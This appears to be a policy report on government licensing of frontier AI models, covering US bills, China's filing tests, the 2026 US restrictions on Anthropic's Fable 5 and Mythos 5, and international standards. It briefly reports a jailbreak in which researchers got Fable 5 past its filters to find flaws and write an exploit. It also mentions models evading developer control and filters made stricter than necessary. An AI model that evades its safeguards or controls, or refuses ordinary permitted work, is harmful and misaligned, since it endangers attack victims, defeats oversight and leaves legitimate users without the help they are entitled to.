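Both bills apply to developers of frontier models and leave the detailed requirements to officials, who can revise them without going back to Congress. This also gives officials wide discretion, so it matters how a developer can challenge a refusal. The SAFE AI sponsors promise "due process". Unless a bill provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act already supplies much of it. An agency that refuses an application must promptly give notice and briefly state its grounds. Before it withdraws a licence, it must normally warn the holder in writing and allow a chance to comply, though it can skip this step for wilful breaches or where public safety requires. A court can set aside a decision it finds arbitrary or contrary to law. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have far less protection, because the company can end their access at its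 sole discretion.

Neither bill will become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse, so Schiff would have to reintroduce his. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring either bill.

Anthropic's draft reverses the burden of proof. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the version Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce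 Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it.

*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge in Washington would then make the decision. This gives developers strong protection against a government that wants to block a model for political reasons, but it also makes gradual harm hard to prevent. If a model helped criminals extort $500,000 from each of a thousand hospitals, the total would be $500 million, half the threshold, even if the judge agreed to add the cases together.

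Anthropic defends its draft AI bill as a set of sensible policies. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) stressed that it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. These are real duties, and most are voluntary under federal law today. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

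When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the MONITOR Act requires the developer to wait, while Anthropic's draft allows the developer to go ahead.

### China's filing system

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use a model without opening it to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

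The provider first tests its own model or hires someone to do so. It then applies to the CAC's provincial office with the test report, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its user agreement. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model before sending the application to Beijing for a final review. A successful provider receives a filing number, which it must display. A business whose service uses a model that has already passed needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. Although officials call the process a filing, it works as a release approval because a provider cannot lawfully open the service to the public without completing it.

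A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out the tests, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. Reviewers read at least 4,000 samples of the training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider also writes at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, ranging from subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. On a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90% of the model's answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary ones. A similar limit on refusals would have helped the security workers whose requests are often blocked by filters on American models.

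The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, an increase of about 15 a month. A government can evidently approve many models without closing the market, though the count leaves out companies that applied unsuccessfully or never applied.

China's example gives less support to the claim that governments will test for the right things. Much of the standard concerns political speech, and its first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". The numerical thresholds apply to the content of a model's answers, not to its skill at breaking into a network. Chinese citizens also cannot vote out the officials who chose these priorities. The filing covers a service, so an extortionist abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model is not using anything the CAC approved.

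### Would licences shut out competitors?

A month after Altman's testimony, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in a Brookings Institution essay, *The three challenges of AI regulation*, that licensing could strengthen the companies that already lead the market. Altman, who had asked for licences, was himself the head of the best-known AI company. An established developer has lawyers, a record of past approvals and older models to sell while it waits. A start-up that has spent its money on a single training run may not survive a six-month delay.

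A threshold would spare smaller developers much of the burden of licensing. Altman proposed to license only work above a certain level, and the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. By a rough calculation, reaching the bill's threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that can pay this much can also pay for a licence application. However, newer chips lower the cost of training, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller developers each year unless somebody raises it.

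Leaving the requirements to companies does not remove the barrier to entry either. Anthropic already decides which firms may build security products on its restricted models, although it sells such a product itself. Large companies may lobby a government agency, but the agency has no product of its own to protect. The claim that market leaders want licences to keep out rivals is also weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, because Anthropic is one of those leaders and its draft does not require approval for releases.

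Delay remains the stronger part of Wheeler's objection. A threshold does not help a new company that is above it and running out of money. A statutory deadline for decisions would help, but an understaffed regulator may meet it by refusing difficult applications.

### Is the science good enough?

A licence requirement needs a test, and the tests for frontier models are still new. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose that governments first gather information about models through national registries, without licensing conditions or mandatory standards. On this view, a legislature that fixes requirements now may make developers pass tests that have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The dispute over perplexity illustrates this risk, since a statute that used loss as its measure would have treated GPT-4o and o1 alike.

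Supporters of licensing can reply that the statute need not contain the test. Congress could require developers to show that a model is acceptably safe and let officials decide, from year to year, what evidence to accept. The SAFE AI Act takes roughly this approach. The drawback is that applicants cannot know far in advance what evidence they will need. Poor tests would also be a problem for a company or a standards body that set the requirements, so the objection applies more to strict requirements in general than to governments in particular.

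How much the immaturity of present tests matters depends on the stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for further tests costs society $1 billion in lost benefits. Releasing it without them could lead to a disaster costing $200 billion, which the tests would prevent. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. Testers can currently show that a model completes a certain kind of attack, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 0.2% chance of disaster from a 1% chance. People who think the worst cases would cost far more than $200 billion will accept licensing with crude tests, while those who doubt those cases will prefer a registry until the tests improve.

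A registry can also help a government prepare for licensing, because officials who have seen many safety evaluations are better able to write requirements. Gaining that experience takes time, which is a serious weakness if dangerous abilities appear as suddenly as they did with Mythos Preview.

### The hospital engineer under government licensing

Under the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and China's filing system, developers or service providers apply to the government, so the hospital engineer would not have to. A regulator would decide whether the model with strong hacking skills could go on sale, but Anthropic or OpenAI would still decide whether she could use it. She might wait longer for a new model, and she would fill in the same company forms once it arrived.

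A regulator could reach her indirectly by attaching conditions to its approval. It might let a company sell the model only to organisations that show written authority for each test, or require the company to answer applications from hospitals within a week. The company would run the checks under the government's requirements. Such conditions could also address problems that companies have little reason to fix, such as the open-ended liability in OpenAI's contract.

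An extortionist who hacks hospitals does not need to pass a government test, and his hacking is already a crime. Requiring government approval for model releases would hinder him mainly by keeping the most capable models from the general public and by stopping American developers from publishing the weights of a model that could carry out the attack for him. A company can withhold its own weights, but only a government can stop its competitors from publishing theirs. That power does not extend to foreign developers, and once they publish a model's weights, people in a country with strict licensing can download them as easily as anyone else.

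## How the United States came to approve model releases in 2026

The MONITOR Act would write into law a practice that federal officials began six months before Schiff introduced the bill. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used its two newest models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 from the public. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for frontier models, and President Trump had just signed an order that disclaimed any such requirement.

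### Executive Order 14409

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it decided itself which organisations could use the model. Officials spent the following weeks working out what role the government should play, with Anthropic's help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes about ten weeks of work with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies.

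The result was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, would decide which models were skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to work with developers to design a voluntary procedure. A developer could ask whether a model in training was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public might wait much longer.

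The section on these reviews ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits this restraint to David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who thought licensing would let the biggest developers capture their regulator. But the disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section. Elsewhere in the order, Trump expressly preserved the powers that other laws give federal departments.

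The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define which models it covered, so developers reading it on 2 June could not tell whether their next models were included. The report also warns that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The benchmark measured only hacking, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen.

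### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of its Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger filters against hacking. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those filters.

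Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, 2026). Breaches would bring financial penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

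The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that business customers could also breach the controls if their internal software automatically sent a foreign employee's request to Fable 5.

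Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got round the model's safeguards. The official also said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

The other company was Amazon. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and all of them, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government could have checked it in an afternoon by running the same prompts on the same models.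 If the result is right, Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

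In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports these terms from Lutnick's letter. In it, Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

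Nobody could have looked up these conditions on 12 June, because Anthropic and the government worked them out afterwards.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), the preview would include 20 partners, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

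OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 preview as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch about twelve days later. The administration had issued no legal order and published no test that the model had to pass.

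The framework Trump ordered in June was supposed to make this more regular. On 3 August the White House announced that officials had finished it on time, but did not publish the text. The benchmark and the threshold for coverage were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

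Some of the framework's contents leaked. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

Companies inside the process had some influence over the text. They sent back edits to a draft, and officials showed them the final version at a meeting in early August. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, Axios reported in September. Developers outside the process had even less information. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

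### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The next step was public but much less demanding. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the pact as telling the companies to police themselves, though it also mentions possible future laws. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

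The pact had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced the first ones after meeting the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The controls are meant partly to stop models from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems. Each company must have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

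Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies may also hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could find that a company had met all of them without learning whether they were adequate.

The table sets out what a developer had to do at each step, who decided on it and who could read it.

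| Step (2026) | What the developer had to do | Who wrote it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing compulsory; it could offer a covered model for review | The president | Everyone, but the benchmark and threshold were to be classified |
| Commerce letter, 12 June | Get a licence before any foreigner used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The Commerce Secretary | Anthropic; everyone after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June |
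| End of the controls, 30 June | Watch for risks, report misuse and cooperate on future models | Commerce, after talks with Anthropic | Reuters saw the letter; Anthropic published its own commitments |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July | Keep to approved partners until the government agreed to a full launch | Two White House offices | No published criteria |
| Framework, August | Offer closed, state-of-the-art models for review | Federal officials, after edits from companies | Participants, who could not copy it |
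| Accord, 29 September | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | The White House and six companies | Everyone |
| Deadlines, 3 December | Hire an auditor and adopt internal standards | The White House and the companies agreed the dates; each company sets its own standards | The dates are public |

The executive order and the Accord were public, and neither required developers to wait for approval. But the government kept Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 off the market, or restricted them, without publishing the requirements each model had to meet for those limits to be lifted.

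### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amounted to a licensing regime, although no single one did. It says Trump decided what standards models had to meet, who got them early and when the public could have them, without explicit authority from Congress to control releases. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as a continuing threat to every other developer. It imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon at the time, which made political motives easier to suspect.

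The administration says that developers take part voluntarily and that it faced a real security problem in June. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

The concern about Mythos-class models was reasonable. If a foreign intelligence service had found a general way round the filters, it could have searched American systems for unpatched flaws, and a few weeks' delay would have done much less harm than that. The evidence for acting against Fable 5 on 12 June was much weaker. Amazon's method was narrow, and Anthropic reports that the government's own testers at CAISI found both the old and new filters extremely strong. The order was also a poor fit for the danger, since a jailbreak is as useful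 to an American criminal as to a foreign one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

The think tank's charge about legal authority needs some qualification, because Lutnick did cite a statute, the Export Control Reform Act. He also used an established tool called an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. But it is unclear whether using a chatbot is an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable user, however, sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or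 code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers. It finds this argument unconvincing because a skilled engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar case, but the court may have little left to decide because Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

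Anthropic had fewer ways to contest the letter than it would have with an ordinary licence. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on warning licence holders and on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot challenge a decision in court merely as arbitrary.

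"De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and early July. Anthropic needed a government licence in the ordinary sense. OpenAI received only a request, but it knew what had happened to a company that had refused one two weeks earlier. The term fits the autumn less well, because the Accord does not require approval for any release. The August framework falls between the two, and how close it comes to licensing depends on what happens to a developer that declines a review.

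### The senators' questions

Members of both parties had been asking for the criteria since June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standards and level of evidence he had applied, and whether he might restrict other companies' models too (Congressman Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

The five Democratic senators who objected to the administration's "opaque" approach put nine questions to six senior officials in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked what standards would justify restricting a model and which officials would decide. They also asked how a company could see the case against it, submit technical evidence and appeal, and how long each stage would take. Other questions covered how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak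 from an unacceptable danger, how it would treat developers with comparable models alike, and what changes officials had asked a company to make to a model, perhaps informally, under the threat of export controls.

The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days. Kessler's evidence to the House in July had already addressed a small part of their request, the lack of a review by other agencies. Publishing the framework might have addressed more, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* shows that the framework was still secret around 10 September, after the deadline.

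Without published criteria, it is especially hard to tell whether companies were treated equally. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers, yet Lutnick's letter named only Anthropic's models. He may have had a good reason, since Fable 5 was the more capable model without its filters, or he may have singled out a company that the administration disliked. Outsiders cannot tell which, including rival developers trying to work out whether their own models are next.

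Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to prepare. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's filters before the launch but still did not foresee that a narrow bypass would lead to the model being taken off the market. A company that faces this risk has good reason to make its filters stricter than necessary. The senators feared that this would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though a share price is weak evidence of what customers will do. Some European lawmakers also worried about relying on American models and described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch", Sobhan reports.

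The hospital engineer would have been affected in the same way. In Executive Order 14409, Trump had told officials to help rural hospitals, among others, get covered models where appropriate. Ten days later, a hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight, even if it had met Anthropic's conditions, and could not find out when the model would return or what had to happen first.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because a published test of hacking skills might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Neither reason applies to the name of the deciding official, the deadline for a decision or the appeal procedure.

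The episode shows how quickly a national government can act. Lutnick cut off access to two models worldwide three days after their release, and within another eighteen days the government had a new filter and commitments from the developer. Nobody can say whether this prevented an attack. But the government could act quickly because Commerce already had the necessary power. Secrecy was not required, so Lutnick could have acted just as fast on 12 June and published his criteria the following week.

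## The case for an international standards body

Foreign governments had no part in the American decision to restrict Fable 5, although their citizens lost access to the model too. Those governments also have no part in approving the foreign models that criminals may use against their hospitals. If an international standards body set the requirements, every country could help write them, and developers and users would have one document to follow instead of dozens.

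### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO develops AI standards through a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. The ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026) set out the procedure, which is the same for every subject.

The joint committee's members are national standards bodies, which are not always part of a government. The American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit, while China's is a state agency. Each country has one vote, so the United States, home of Anthropic and OpenAI, has the same voting power as a country with no AI industry. A company cannot vote or propose a standard in its own name. It has to persuade its national body or work through an international association formally linked to the committee.

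The countries that take an active part in the committee have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal. To pass, it needs a two-thirds majority, and at least four or five of the countries in favour must supply experts (the number depends on the committee's size). A no vote is not counted if the country gives no reasons for it.

The experts then write a draft in a working group. They take part as individuals, though many work for companies with a stake in the result. Once they agree, the committee's members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus, meaning that no important interest maintains "sustained opposition" on a substantive issue. Consensus does not require unanimity, and no country has a veto.

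The draft then goes to a 12-week vote open to all national members, including those not on the committee. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from active committee members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If 32 active members vote, with 22 for and 10 against, the draft fails despite 69% support because 31% of the votes are against it. If eight other countries also vote yes, the ten opponents make up exactly a quarter of the 40 votes, and the draft passes. A large minority can therefore block a standard, but the United States and China could not do so by themselves in a vote of this size.

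If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, the final draft normally goes to a further six-week vote with the same thresholds. A project that has not reached that stage within 36 months automatically loses its place in the programme, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

Users can expect each published standard to stay the same until its "stability date", which for a first edition is at most five years away. Before then, the committee has to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, and a confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee can also start a revision early, but the new text has to go through drafting and voting again.

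### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The most direct way for a government to make an ISO standard compulsory is to refer to it in law. Since February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices have incorporated ISO 13485:2016, so a manufacturer that sells in the United States must organise its design, production and handling of complaints as the standard requires. Because the rules specify the 2016 edition, a newer one would have no legal force there until the agency adopted it. ISO 13485 covers only how a manufacturer works, and the agency still reviews riskier devices itself before they go on sale.

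The EU often uses a gentler method, the presumption of conformity. A law sets the goals, and the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use another method, but they then have to prove that it meets the law, so most find it easier to follow the standard.

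World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also push governments towards international standards. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species although an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifying word. But the agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. Governments can also invoke national security, as they probably would for a model that can hack. The WTO rule would therefore do less to make frontier AI requirements uniform than it has for food and machinery.

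Buyers can make a standard binding without legislation. A hospital, for example, can require a security certificate from any company that wants its contract. This works quickly, but only on suppliers who need the customer, so it puts no pressure on a developer that gives its model weights away.

The USB-C connector shows how an industry standard can become law. A group of technology companies published the design in 2014, and the IEC adopted it as an international standard two years later. In 2022 the EU passed a law that refers to the IEC standard and requires the connector on phones, tablets and many other devices. Apple, which had used its own connector on iPhones since 2012, switched in 2023. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written for vetted access could follow a similar path, although an official can check the socket on a phone far more easily than why a customer wants to hack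 a network.

### What the AI standards certify

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, assign responsibilities and correct its mistakes. It chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can leave out any of the standard's 38 listed controls if it justifies the omission. ISO does not certify organisations itself. They pay private auditors to check that they have the procedures and follow them.

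Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, fifteen months before it announced Mythos Preview. The auditor had no reason to ask how well a future model could break into a network, and the company did not need a new certificate when it learned how well Mythos Preview could do so. The certificate does not show that the company's models are safe or that the people who use them are competent, though a certified company may well handle such a discovery better than a careless one.

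The European standards for the AI Act, which are running late, apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. They cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The quality management standard resembles ISO/IEC 42001 but follows the Act's legal duties more closely. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider checks its own compliance, without outside certification. The list does not include testing a hospital's network for weaknesses.

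| Standard | What an assessor examines | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | That any particular model is safe |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | An auditor that certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | That the organisations' own risk limits are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's procedures for information security | That its staff will use a hacking model responsibly |
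| prEN 18286, the European draft on quality management | A provider's procedures for building high-risk systems | That a general-purpose model is fit for release |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | A body that examines and certifies people, in any field | What a user of advanced AI needs to know |

No ISO/IEC standard appears to set conditions for using a frontier model, or a level of danger above which a developer must not release one. ISO/IEC 17024 comes closest to setting conditions for users, since an examining body could follow it to run a test like the AI Driver's Licence, but somebody would still have to write the syllabus. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation decides what skills its own staff need.

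The nearest equivalent for frontier models is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Until a European standard replaces the code, developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They have to assess and reduce severe risks and report to the European Commission, but they do not need its permission to release a model. Countries outside the EU had no vote on the code.

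Government scientists are still doing preliminary work on formal standards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guide from an international network of public AI institutes. The network's members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The guide covers how to evaluate a model. This is a necessary step towards a licence requirement, but a regulator would still have to decide what result is good enough. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) described an effort to develop practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. It also warned that risks now emerge during development, so a standard that applied only at release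 would miss some of them.

### Why countries might want common requirements

The main reason for an international standards body is that a frontier model is much harder to build than to run. Once a developer publishes a model, or a thief steals it, people in many countries can use it. Suppose twenty countries have developers who can build a strong hacking model. If only nineteen of those countries license it strictly, an extortionist can still use a model from the twentieth. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect country-by-country regulation to be inadequate in some places and fragmented in others.

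Competition between countries can discourage governments from setting strict licence requirements. A government that demands six months of testing may fear that its developers will move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals. Common requirements could reassure governments that other countries' developers face the same rules, as a national law reassures developers about their domestic competitors.

Common requirements would also help the many countries that have no frontier developer. Such a country can ban a foreign model, but it has little influence over how the developer builds and tests it, and it may lack the experts to judge the result. A seat on an international committee would give it a vote and access to other countries' expertise. The committee would also give some weight to those whom the developer's own government has little reason to consider. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres,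 made this case in Geneva in July 2026, saying that when countries align on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology" (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

An ISO committee is also more open than the American government was with its August framework. ISO members see the drafts, receive a report of the comments and the committee's replies, and can appeal decisions. The public usually has to buy the finished standard, but a developer can at least find out what it requires.

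These are good arguments, but only the last is an argument for ISO. A loophole in one country stays open if that country can ignore the standard, and a voluntary standard will not reassure a government that fears foreign competition. Dangerous models call for common requirements that countries enforce. The case is also stronger for release approvals than for user licences. A single user licence would spare specialists who work in several countries some repeated applications, but a country can vet its own hospital engineers without waiting for other countries.

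Countries are more likely to agree on tests for dangers that every government fears, such as biological weapons, attacks on power grids and models that escape human control, than on tests for political values. Few democracies would want to test models against the "core socialist values" in China's chatbot standard.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a way to enforce international requirements without an international police force. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own laws. It would cover civilian AI but not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

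1. States set up the organisation, perhaps starting with a small group. Together with national regulators and companies, it writes minimum standards for the regulation of AI.
2. Each state puts those standards into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a national regulator would license large data centres, the companies that train large models, and the development and deployment of each such model.
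3. The organisation examines whether the state has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the jurisdiction.
4. Certified states refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified jurisdiction went into making them. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to such places.
5. Optionally, a state must adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

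The last step addresses a weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is costly, so each government would prefer to leave it to the others. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, they apply unless a government acts to remove them. Trager and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. International aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency sets standards for pilots' licences but does not issue them.

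An IAIO certificate would depend on whether a country's regulator was doing its job. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on whether a company follows its own procedures, and the AI Driver's Licence would depend on whether a person had passed a test. Under the IAIO scheme, a careful developer in a badly regulated country could therefore lose foreign customers. This gives companies a reason to press their government for better regulation, but they could keep losing customers until the government acts.

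The proposal would also cover more models than recent American bills. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill. By the same rough calculation as for the bill, reaching this lower threshold would cost a developer about $1.4 million. Trager and colleagues expect the threshold to need adjustment as training methods improve.

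Secrecy is one of the hardest problems. Inspectors who study the most advanced models could learn how to build them and pass the knowledge to a rival state. This is why Trager and colleagues leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, although a small country could ask the organisation to inspect its companies instead. But the people who write the standards also need to know what the latest methods can do, and a state may not want to tell them. The state could recommend a requirement without explaining the technical reason, but other countries would then have to take it on trust. A smaller group of friendly states might share more with one another, but it would have less authority over other countries.

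The threat of trade restrictions is also least credible against the countries that matter most. If Congress never passed a licensing law, the United States could not be certified, and member countries would have to turn away goods and services made with the help of American models. Few governments would accept that harm to their own economies. Customs officers would also struggle to find out which model was used to design a car or write a program. The scheme could put pressure on a small country that wanted to become a haven for careless developers, but the United States and China would have to join willingly. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. Those states would find this more attractive than a board where each country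 has one vote.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

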